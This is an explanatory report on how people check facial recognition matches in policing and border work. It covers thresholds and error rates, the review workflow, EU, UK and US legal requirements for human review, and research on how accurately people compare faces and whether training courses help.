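# Human review of facial recognition in practice: skills, staffing and funding

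## Where people check the output of facial recognition

Facial recognition software measures how alike two images of faces are. Police forces use it to identify people on CCTV and to find wanted people in crowds. Border agencies use it to match travellers to their passports, and some shops and welfare offices use it on customers and claimants. The software only measures resemblance, so someone still has to decide whether two images show the same person. Laws and police policies commonly require a person to make that decision before anyone acts on the match. "Reviewer" means anyone who makes this decision, from a specialist with years of training to a constable looking at a phone.

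### From a face to a score

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, breaks the process into three steps. The software first finds a face in the image. It then turns the features of the face into a template, which is a list of numbers. In most current systems a neural network does this, after training on many photographs until two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. Last, the software compares the template with one or more stored templates and computes a similarity score for each pair. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, taken as vectors $a$ and $b$:

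$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Vendors rescale their scores in different ways, often to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.6 is one algorithm's measure of how similar two images are, not a 60% chance that they show the same person. The same score from another vendor's product may mean something else.

Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, the score above which the software reports a possible match. Some British police systems use 0.6, according to POST, and a Home Office trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025 used 0.64, according to Biometric Update. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false matches (possible matches between images of two different people), but more wanted people then walk past without an alert. The threshold also determines how many possible matches the reviewer has to check and what share of them are false.

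In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, an independent testing laboratory, tested the algorithm that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. According to the Home Office's public guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the algorithm at the two forces' settings picked out 89% of the people who were on a watchlist, the list of faces that police load for a deployment. At worst it wrongly flagged 1 passer-by in 6,000, when the watchlist held 10,000 images.

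The length of the list matters because the software compares each face with every entry. If $q$ is the chance of a false match in a single comparison and the list has $N$ entries, then the chance of at least one false match, treating the comparisons as independent, is

$$1-(1-q)^N \approx Nq \quad \text{when } Nq \text{ is small.}$$

The laboratory's worst case therefore corresponds to a $q$ of about 1 in 60 million. The Police National Database, which British forces share, holds more than 16.5 million facial records. At the same $q$, roughly one search in four would return a false match. This is only an illustration, since the database uses a different algorithm with its own settings. But a threshold that suits a van with a short watchlist could leave people with many false matches to check when used on a national database.

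False match rates also differ between groups of people. In 2025, testers found that a common retrospective algorithm produced more false positives for Black and Asian faces. POST reports the highest rate, 9.9% at a threshold of 0.8, for Black women.

### One-to-one and one-to-many

A passport gate makes a one-to-one comparison, in which the software checks the traveller's face against the one image that belongs to the identity they claim. Police mostly run one-to-many searches, in which the software compares a probe image, the picture of the unknown person, with every image in a reference database. These searches are harder to review because the software picks the few most similar faces out of thousands or millions, so even the wrong ones tend to be lookalikes.

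A facial recognition search can return only people in the reference database. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) points out that in the United States, someone who has never had contact with the police runs no risk of a false match against a database of mugshots. Police there keep mugshots even after an acquittal.

British police run one-to-many searches in three ways:

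- Retrospective facial recognition is a search after the event with a still image, for example from CCTV. All forces in England and Wales use it. Together British law enforcement bodies make more than 300,000 search requests a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, though several forces make fewer than a thousand.
- Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist while they are in view of a camera. POST counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using it as of March 2026.
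- Operator-initiated facial recognition is a search that an officer makes on the spot by photographing someone with a phone. South Wales and Gwent police adopted it first. Merseyside has since put it on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area, as Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* reported.

### The path of a CCTV image

One case in the Home Office guide began when a woman reported that a stranger had tried to attack her after she got off a bus. Police matched CCTV footage of the man to a custody photograph that was 14 years old, and arrested him within 48 hours. The guide gives only the outcome, but several people normally handle an image like this.

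The investigator, the officer in charge of the case, collects the footage, chooses a frame and sends it to an operator trained in the search software. The operator judges whether the frame shows enough of the face to be worth searching and, if it does, uploads it. The software returns a candidate list, a ranked set of the most similar custody photographs.

In the Home Office's account, the operator then acts as the reviewer. The reviewer decides whether any of the candidates is the person in the frame, and must be able to answer that none of them is. When the custody photograph is 14 years old, the reviewer also has to judge which differences ageing could explain.

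A force can instead send the pair of images to a facial examiner, a specialist who compares faces feature by feature and documents the result. The examiner judges how strongly the features support or count against the conclusion that both images show the same person. The Home Office's description of a routine search does not include this step, so the term "specially trained operator" does not imply a facial examiner.

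If the reviewer reports a possible match, it goes back to the investigator, who decides what to do about it. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* (2026), a report by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, treats corroboration as essential here. Corroboration is evidence from outside the face match that links the person to the event, such as a travel record or a fingerprint. A second look at the same two photographs does not count, and a witness's identification may not either. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, gives the example of detectives who put the computer's lookalike into a line-up. A witness who then picks out the lookalike has added little, because the software chose whom the witness would see.

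Investigators have missed obvious differences between a suspect and the person in the footage. Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 over a stolen phone, although he has visible tattoos on his arms and the person in the video had none. In 2024, the National Academies described six wrongful arrests, including Oliver's, and attributed such cases to a mixture of overconfidence in the technology, poor images and poor police practice.

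A supervisor decides whether the investigator has enough evidence to go further. In Detroit, since a 2024 court settlement over another of the six arrests, detectives have had to document independent evidence and get a supervisor's review before seeking a warrant. An auditor later checks a sample of past searches to decide whether staff followed the rules. British police forces have to audit 1% of their search records, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

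### The path of a live alert

Western Australia trialled live facial recognition from June to October 2026. The procedure below comes from *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the Western Australia Police Force's public page on the trial.

An authorising officer of superintendent rank or above makes the first decisions well before any alert: whether a deployment is necessary and proportionate, whether the location is appropriate, and which categories of people go on the watchlist. Early in the trial, the watchlist held about 4,000 people. Biometric Update described an alert that came halfway through a press conference by the police commissioner, Col Blanch. Officers approached a woman in the crowd who was wanted for failing to appear in court.

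A camera on or near a marked police vehicle picks up a face, and the software makes a template and compares it with the list. If a score exceeds the threshold, an officer checks the alert, weighing how alike the two images look, the similarity score, and any environmental or technical factors that might have affected the result. If the images seem to match, an officer may speak to the person to confirm who they are. An alert alone is not grounds for arrest. British practice is similar. According to a paper published by a UK Parliament committee, the officer decides first whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to engage with the person, and then what action to take.

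The officer who checks the screen does not have to be the one who makes the stop. Statewatch reported that when the Metropolitan Police mounted fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, staff monitored them remotely while other officers waited in the street. The officer in the street can look at the images again or rely on the colleague at the screen, and an outsider cannot easily tell which has happened. In operator-initiated use, one officer may take the photograph, read the result and decide what to do next, all in front of the person photographed.

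Live and retrospective reviewers work under different constraints. A live reviewer has to decide before the person walks out of reach, but can confirm the person's identity by asking for a name or a document. A retrospective reviewer doesn't have to keep up with a crowd, but has no one to ask. People on a watchlist are usually there for a known reason, often a warrant, so the police need to establish whether the passer-by is the person listed. After a retrospective search, they must also find out whether the person committed the offence.

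### The error rate a reviewer faces

Across 100 deployments, the Western Australian system scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of which the force classed as incorrect. The force gives its error rate as 0.00065%, which is nine divided by the number of faces scanned. But reviewers see only the faces that raise an alert, and the error rate among those was 3.1%, or about one in 32.

The same gap appears in figures from the trial's first three months, reported in Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*, and in the figures POST gives for London.

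| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Incorrect alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, first week | over 130,000 | 33 | 2 | about 0.0015% | 6.1% |
| Western Australia, first three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | about 3 million (implied by the rate) | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |

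These percentages are based on very few errors. Nine errors in 292 is compatible with a long-run rate of about 1.5% to 6%. London's rate is below that range, and the published totals do not show why. The watchlists and crowds differed, and the thresholds may have differed too. The Western Australian force describes its threshold only as "conservative".

The share of wrong alerts also depends on how many of the people passing the camera are on the watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people pass and 20 of them are on the list. On the National Physical Laboratory's figures, the system would correctly flag about 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag up to 17 other people, so nearly half the alerts could be wrong. If 200 of the passers-by were on the list, the same software at the same threshold would produce about 178 correct alerts and still no more than 17 wrong ones, or 9% of the total. So when a force moves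 its van from a station frequented by wanted people to a family event, a much larger share of the alerts its reviewers see can be wrong. At the Perth Royal Show, the Western Australian system raised one alert for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,700 over the whole trial.

Because so few alerts were wrong, an officer who approved all 292 without looking at them would have been right 283 times. High agreement between reviewers and the software therefore does not show that the reviewers are checking the alerts. It would be more useful to know how many of the nine wrong alerts an officer rejected at the screen, and how many ended with an officer stopping the wrong person. The trial's headline totals do not separate the two.

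Retrospective reviewers seem to face the opposite mix. In a joint review of retrospective search, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, of which 81, about 2%, produced a positive match or a lead. Some of the other searches may have failed because the image was poor or because a reviewer overlooked the right face. Even so, these reviewers spend most of their time looking at people who are not the suspect, and they risk choosing the closest lookalike when the suspect is not on the list.

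### What a meaningful review needs

Legal definitions of human review vary. In practical terms, a review is meaningful if the reviewer is able to reject the system's answer and does reject wrong ones. That takes six things:

- Skill: the reviewer can tell whether two photographs of a stranger show the same person, including when the software has picked out a lookalike.
- Independence: the reviewer forms a judgement from the images, without leaning on the score or on a colleague's answer.
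- Understanding: the reviewer knows what a score means, how the system fails and what police may do with a possible match. This is separate from skill at comparing faces, and a person can have either without the other.
- Authority: the reviewer can reject a match, or return an entire candidate list as containing nobody, and colleagues will act on that.
- Time: the reviewer can look properly before the person leaves or the next request arrives.
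- Supervision: someone more senior checks decisions and corrects bad habits. The UK's data protection regulator asked forces for this in August 2026, as Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reported.

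## What the law requires of a human reviewer

The EU's AI Act and Washington State's facial recognition statute both require a trained reviewer with the authority to reject a match. Neither sets a minimum time for each check, a staffing level or a budget. British police work under older, more general law, and by mid-November 2026 the government had not yet introduced its promised bill.

### The EU AI Act

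Most of the duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for remote biometric identification, which means finding out who someone is by comparing them with a reference database, without their active involvement and usually at a distance. The European Commission's guidance page *Biometrics* counts a search for a burglary suspect filmed by a private CCTV camera as remote identification. It excludes one-to-one comparisons, such as unlocking a phone. It also excludes a camera at a stadium entrance that checks arrivals against a list of banned people, because the arrivals step in front of it themselves. A shopkeeper who uses a camera over the door to check customers against a watchlist of suspected thieves could not easily tell from these examples whether this counts as remote identification.

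The Act divides duties between the provider, which makes the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14(4) is mainly the provider's concern. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which carries the text as it stood in late July 2026, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
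- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with less checking than it deserves;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all;
- interrupt it, for example with a stop button.

A provider could probably meet most of the listed requirements with a good manual, an on-screen warning and a "reject" button. The requirements do not include skill at comparing faces. Their only remedy for automation bias is awareness of it, so a provider need not, for instance, hide the similarity score until the reviewer has made a decision.

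The deployer's main duty is in Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows 70 numbered definitions, none of them for competence. A police force could take the word to mean a day's course on the software or years of practice in comparing faces. The Act does not define "support" either, although a reviewer who wanted more time or colleagues would have to rely on that word.

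Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. A police force with two reviewers and a long backlog is therefore not obviously in breach, provided both reviewers are competent and trained.

Police also need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest, to search recorded images in a criminal investigation. The Act exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence, which seems to include the most ordinary search, identifying a face on CCTV. Police may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. The clause's wording does not require corroboration, so a force could argue that a reviewer's agreement is enough.

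Police may use live facial recognition in public places only to find victims and missing people, prevent serious threats, or locate suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. These limits should shorten watchlists and so reduce the number of alerts that officers have to check.

### The two-person rule and its exception

Article 14(5) applies only to remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

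"Separately" could mean that the second reviewer must not know what the first decided, or only that each reviewer must record their own confirmation. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, favours the less demanding reading. It allows the system's operator to be one of the two reviewers, warns against unnecessary burden and delay, and suggests that automatic log entries for the two checks could be sufficient. The difference matters because the accuracy a second reviewer adds depends partly on whether they know the first one's answer.

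The amount of extra work depends on the kind of search, because a match that the first reviewer rejects does not need a second check. If there are $A$ results to review, each check takes time $t$, and the first reviewer confirms a share $c$ of them, the total is

$$At(1+c)$$

In the Western Australian trial, 97% of live alerts were correct, so having a second reviewer check every match the first accepts would nearly double the work, and both reviewers would have to be available at the same time. Only about 2% of Police Scotland's retrospective searches produced a positive match or a lead. Choosing a lookalike is the main danger in these searches, and a second check would add only about 2% to the work, or somewhat more if first reviewers accept many lookalikes.

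Under an exception in Article 14(5), the two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Those fields probably cover most uses of remote identification by public bodies. Four of the seven examples of remote identification in the Commission's guidance involve finding offenders or suspects. The Act's definition of law enforcement also includes work done on behalf of the police, so the exception could cover contractors too.

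If every member state used the exception to the full, the rule would bind mainly private companies and public bodies with no policing or border role, such as a public broadcaster searching its archive for well-known faces. But the exception applies only where a law treats the second check as disproportionate. Judging by the Scottish figures, a government would struggle to argue that cost makes the check disproportionate for retrospective searches. Even under the exception, Article 26(2) requires the one remaining reviewer to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

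### Later dates and a weaker training duty

The Act's rules on reviewers do not apply yet. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The restrictions on live police use are already in force.

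The same package weakened Article 4, which covers the staff of any organisation that uses AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. Under the old wording, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and a new sentence clarifies that they need not guarantee a particular level for any individual.

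Even the old duty was hard to enforce. In its *AI literacy questions and answers*, written about the original wording, the European Commission advised that organisations did not have to measure what their employees knew. An organisation could now plausibly comply by offering a suitable course, without checking whether anyone had learned from it. The course would cover informed use of AI and awareness of its risks, so someone could complete it and still be poor at telling two strangers' faces apart.

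Until December 2027, Article 4 contains the Act's only general training duty for users of facial recognition. After that, Article 26(2) will set a higher standard for high-risk systems.

### Decisions that rest solely on a machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. Article 11 of a separate directive sets a similar rule for police. Both articles restrict decisions in which no person takes part, so an organisation can avoid the restriction by adding a human reviewer. Neither specifies how that reviewer should check a match.

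European regulators tried to close that loophole in guidelines adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, a human check counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it, even though the lender formally decided on the loan. The case concerned credit, and the court's reasoning may not apply to police alerts. If it does, a police force whose officers stopped everyone the software flagged could not rely on the officers' presence alone as human review.

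The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put a similar test into statute, with parallel provisions for police. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not specify how much skill or time a reviewer needs for their involvement to be meaningful.

The arrest of Alvi Choudhury in January 2026 shows that a person may gain little from these rules. Police held Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for nearly ten hours after a retrospective search wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes, and he is claiming damages. Thames Valley Police said officers had made their own visual assessment first, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. If they did, the decision was not solely automated, unless a court found the assessment was a formality.

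### Washington and Colorado

The Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition*, which took effect in July 2021, requires state and local agencies to subject decisions with legal or similarly significant effects to "meaningful human review". The reviewers must have had the training that the statute prescribes and have the authority to alter the decision. Article 22 covers nearly the same decisions, but under it human review is only a way to avoid a restriction.

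Washington's law requires periodic training for everyone who operates a facial recognition system or processes personal data obtained from it, which seems to include an investigator who receives a possible match. The training must cover the system's capabilities and limitations, how to interpret and act on its output and, where relevant, the human review requirement. This training rule covers more people than Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which applies only to those assigned to oversight. But Washington's law does not require a set number of hours, a test or practice in comparing faces.

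Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US* pointed out that the definition lets an agency use facial recognition to deny people access to basic services as long as a trained person has the power to overturn the result. The definition describes the reviewer's qualifications but not what the review must involve, so an agency could satisfy it with someone who barely looks at the images.

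Other parts of the statute make up for some of this. An agency must test a system in operational conditions before using it for decisions of this kind. It must also publish a report that covers the rate of false matches, how the agency will deal with error rates above 1%, and its training procedures. The report does not have to give the number of reviewers. Police may not use a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the standard that American police must meet for an arrest. None of the chapter applies to the state's driver licensing department or to agencies that work with a federal agency to verify travellers at airports and seaports.

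Colorado adopted almost the same definition of meaningful human review in 2022, along with the ban on using a match as the sole basis for probable cause. Elsewhere in the United States, some municipalities ban police use of facial recognition and others have no clear regulations, according to Peterson, Jackson and colleagues (2023) in *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition*. In Detroit, the main safeguards for an arrest come from a court settlement.

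### The Bridges case

The leading British judgment on live facial recognition is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force after it used the technology in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. Its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the technology. Its data protection assessment was deficient, and it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

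The force relied partly on its human check. Officers stopped someone only after people, including at least one police officer, had agreed with the software's match. The judges did not accept this as an answer to the possible bias. They pointed out that people also make mistakes about identity, and that criminal courts have long known the dangers of identification evidence. A British force therefore cannot use its reviewers as a reason not to test its software. The court did not set a standard for how well those reviewers must perform.

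Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, brought a later challenge. The Metropolitan Police had stopped Thompson in 2024 after its system matched him to a picture of his brother. In April 2026, Biometric Update reported, the High Court rejected the challenge, finding that the force's revised policy put sufficient legal constraints on its use of the cameras.

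### The British plan for a new law

The law these courts applied is scattered across several sources. According to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), a Croydon resident would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the local force's policies and assessments to understand the basis for live facial recognition on their high street. The consultation proposed replacing this patchwork with a single framework for law enforcement. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, replied in its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (February 2026) that data protection law must remain central.

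The government announced its plans on 4 November 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises a specific law, an independent watchdog, a statutory code of practice for police and a separate code for businesses such as shops. Its formal reply to the consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), extends the framework to other public bodies, which the original proposal covered only when they were doing law enforcement work.

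Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* described the watchdog as having the power to pause deployments. The Home Office describes a narrower power. In extreme cases, the watchdog could take enforcement action that might end in a court injunction against a force, so a judge would decide whether to stop the deployments.

The announcement has almost nothing on reviewers. Its one reference to a human decision is a quotation from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who assumes that a police officer will make the final decision. It mentions £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans but gives no figure for the people who will check the alerts. The government had committed more than £26 million to a national facial recognition system earlier in the year, according to Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition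 procurement under scrutiny in UK policing inquiry*.

Members of the public who took part in the Home Office's discussions had asked for more, namely regular audits and specialised training for handling misidentifications. The code of practice for police could include both, but the government has not written it yet and plans to consult the new watchdog first.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but noted gaps in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He asked which safeguards would be in the Act itself and which in the code, and whether the new watchdog would have enough resources. The policing minister had said in October that the Police Reform Bill would include the framework, but on 17 November Webster was still waiting for the government to introduce it in Parliament.

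### Twenty seconds and no rejections

Whether a human review counts as proper depends on which law applies. This is true, for example, when a reviewer has attended the required course, sees every match before anyone acts on it and is free to reject any of them, but has 20 seconds for each and has never rejected one.

| Rule | Would this reviewer satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Probably. An objector would have to argue that 20 seconds is not the "necessary support", or that the record shows a lack of competence. |
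| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Not alone. A second reviewer with the same habits might complete the requirement, and police may be exempt from it. |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Doubtful. A regulator could call the check a token gesture, in which case the decision would count as solely automated. |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Doubtful. It would depend on what a court took "meaningful" to mean. |
| Washington and Colorado statutes | Yes. The reviewer has the training and the authority. |

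Under the two data protection laws the outcome would turn on evidence about the checking itself, and a perfect record of approvals is weaker evidence than it looks. If a share $e$ of matches is wrong, and errors occur independently, the chance that a careful reviewer sees $n$ matches without meeting a wrong one is

$$(1-e)^n$$

At Western Australia's error rate of 3.1% of alerts, a reviewer has a 53% chance of seeing no wrong alerts in the first 20 and a 4% chance of seeing none in the first 100. At London's rate of about 0.5%, the chance of seeing none in the first 100 is still 62%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a reviewer would need to check about 95 alerts in Western Australia or about 620 in London. The Western Australian trial produced roughly three alerts per deployment, so an officer who checked all of them would need more than 30 deployments to reach 95 alerts.

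The same habit would become obvious much sooner in retrospective searches. If only about 2% of searches produce a useful result, as in Scotland, a reviewer who named a suspect in each of their first ten searches would almost certainly have named several wrong people.

The reason for a 20-second review also differs between the two settings. A passer-by at an ordinary walking pace covers nearly 30 metres in that time, so a live reviewer may be unable to take longer. A retrospective reviewer is usually short of time because of the number of requests, and an employer can give them more time by hiring more reviewers. None of the laws in the table makes this distinction.

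An auditor might not be able to tell from the legally required records how carefully a reviewer checked matches. For remote identification systems, Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs that identify the people who verified a match, but it does not specifically require a record of how long they took or how many matches they rejected. Washington's agencies must keep enough records to audit compliance with their own policies, but those policies do not have to mention either figure.

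## How accurately people compare unfamiliar faces

None of these laws sets an accuracy standard for reviewers. The average person makes errors in 20% to 30% of comparisons between strangers' faces, according to *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023). Reviewers of facial recognition results usually have a harder task, because the software presents them with lookalikes.

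### Friends and strangers

People can recognise a friend in a blurred photograph because they have learned how the friend's face varies with lighting, angle and expression. They don't know how a stranger's face varies, so when two photographs differ, they can't be sure whether the cause is the camera, the lighting, ageing or a different person. People comparing strangers also rely more on hair, ears and the outline of the face than on the eyes, nose and mouth, according to research that Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues summarise in *Peepers & Pixels* (2025). A haircut can therefore lead them to mistake two photographs of the same person for photographs of different people.

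Accuracy depends heavily on the photographs. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, where both photographs of a person come from a single session, 300 untrained people judged 89.9% of pairs correctly. The Kent Face Matching Test uses photographs taken almost nine months apart on average, with less control over pose and lighting. Sixty untrained people judged 66% of those pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

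Checking photo ID for a living does not seem to make people better at matching faces. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports a test in which passport officers compared photographs on ID cards with the people presenting them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. On other tests they did no better than students or the general public. Some officers were very accurate, but they were not the ones with the longest service or the most training.

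### Finding a face in a candidate list

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) ran the closest laboratory equivalent to a retrospective search in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They took real Australian passport applications and used commercial software to search more than a million passport photographs for the eight faces most similar to each applicant. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not among the eight.

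In a first experiment, 36 students had no time limit on each list and were right for 45% of adult applicants, 41% of adolescents and young adults, and 39% of children. The adults' two photographs were taken an average of nearly ten years apart. In a second experiment, three groups had 18 seconds per list.

| Group | People tested | Lists answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
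| Passport staff who check lists as one of many tasks | 24 | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Guessing at random among the nine possible answers would be right 11% of the time, so the passport staff clearly got some useful information from the photographs. But answering "none of these" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the staff did. Staff who used the software at work checked about 60 such lists a day.

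The examiners did better because they chose the wrong person less often. When the applicant was in the list, they overlooked the right face about as often as everyone else. This pattern is useful in police work, where choosing a lookalike can lead to an arrest.

Individual passport officers and examiners scored anywhere from 20% to 85%, and years of service did not predict who did well. White and colleagues therefore recommended selecting staff with a test that resembles the job. A rough calculation shows how much this could achieve. If scores follow a normal distribution and an employer keeps the best-scoring share $p$ of its staff, average accuracy rises by

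$$r\,\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{p}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of accuracy among the staff, $r$ is the correlation between the selection test and performance in the job, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. For the best quarter, $\varphi(z)/p$ is about 1.27, and $\sigma$ among the passport staff was 15.9 percentage points. A perfect test would raise the average from 48% to 68%, almost the examiners' level. A test with a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 58%. Either way, a quarter of the staff would have to do all of the checking.

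The experiment may overstate how accurate reviewers are in practice. Applicants appeared in half of the lists, whereas perhaps one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and people tend to miss what they rarely see. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals, found that they failed to detect fake IDs when fakes were rare. An officer checking live alerts is in a similar position, because few of the alerts are wrong. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites experiments in which people also became less accurate at spotting mismatches during a long session and under time pressure.

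### Examiners and super-recognisers

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested 57 forensic examiners and several other groups, including super-recognisers (people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces). All participants rated the same 20 pairs of photographs on a scale from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The researchers had chosen these pairs because they were hard for people and earlier algorithms.

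The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a participant gives a randomly chosen same-person pair a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUC}=P(r_{\text{same}}>r_{\text{diff}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{\text{same}}=r_{\text{diff}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Group | People tested | Median AUC | Share scoring above the 95th percentile of students |
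|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Professionals trained for quicker comparisons | 30 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 5%, by definition |

The differences among the top three groups were not statistically significant. Each of those groups included at least one person who scored below the median student, so an employer can't rely on a job title as proof of skill. The super-recognisers had no formal training in comparing faces, which shows that selection alone can produce specialist-level accuracy. The examiners had trained extensively, but training may not fully explain their score, because people who are good with faces may also be more likely to become examiners and stay in the job. The students may have scored lower partly because they took the test in one sitting, while the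 others had three months.

The 2023 study by Towler and colleagues compared how examiners and super-recognisers work. On a professional proficiency test of 20 pairs, 16 examiners had an AUC of 91.0%, 37 super-recognisers 88.0% and 106 novices 76.2%. The difference between examiners and super-recognisers was not significant, but the examiners spent an average of 8.7 hours on the test and the super-recognisers 1.1 hours. On another test, super-recognisers did better than students when they had two seconds to look at each pair, but examiners did so only when they had 30 seconds.

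A super-recogniser's talent is especially valuable at a live screen, where the reviewer may have only seconds, and an examiner's method is more valuable when a case can wait. Many of the super-recognisers' errors on the proficiency test were highly confident judgements that two different people were the same, a weakness that matters to the police. The examiners made no errors of that kind, and they called nearly 10% of comparisons inconclusive, compared with 0.27% for the super-recognisers. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) also found that super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends of the scale.

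Towler and colleagues screened 1,600 people with three online tests to recruit 24 super-recognisers, a rate of 1.5%. At that rate, a force of 1,000 officers would have about 15, although a less strict cut-off would yield more. Bate, Portch and Mestry point out in *When two fields collide* (2021) that researchers also define super-recognisers differently and use different tests to identify them. A force would do better to test its officers on the kind of comparison they will make. The tests in *Selecting police super-recognisers* do this with photographs taken years apart and lookalikes that facial recognition software had picked.

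### Whether training courses work

Most organisations send their staff on training courses. Towler, Kemp and colleagues reviewed eleven courses from police forces, passport offices, border agencies and a biometrics company in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019). Most lasted one day. All taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature, but fewer than half mentioned that the task is difficult, and only two gave error rates.

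The researchers tested four of the courses by measuring trainees' accuracy before and after, and comparing any change with that of people who took unrelated or ineffective training.

- Two one-hour online courses, from Australia and Finland, made no difference to the accuracy of 60 students.
- A half-day course made no difference to 204 staff at an Australian government agency, who had done the work for an average of seven years. Afterwards, 93% of them believed that they had improved.
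- A three-day course for a British police service produced small gains on two tests with clear photographs. On a test built from the service's own kind of casework, which paired mugshots with poorer images such as CCTV stills, the 32 trainees scored 72% after the course. Untrained students scored 71%.

The half-day course may have done some harm, because trainees left more confident but no more skilled. A police force could cite such a course as proof that its reviewers were trained, even though they would be just as likely as before to pick the wrong person.

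The study did not cover the longer preparation that examiners receive, which includes mentoring by senior colleagues, repeated practice and feedback on their decisions. Towler and colleagues thought these might explain much of the examiners' skill. Novices also become somewhat more accurate when told to compare individual features, and the three-day course may have helped for that reason. The evidence is therefore against short courses, but it does not show how much a year or two of supervised work could improve an average person's accuracy. An employer that needs better reviewers within months has more reason to test its existing staff and choose the best.

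### What better algorithms have changed

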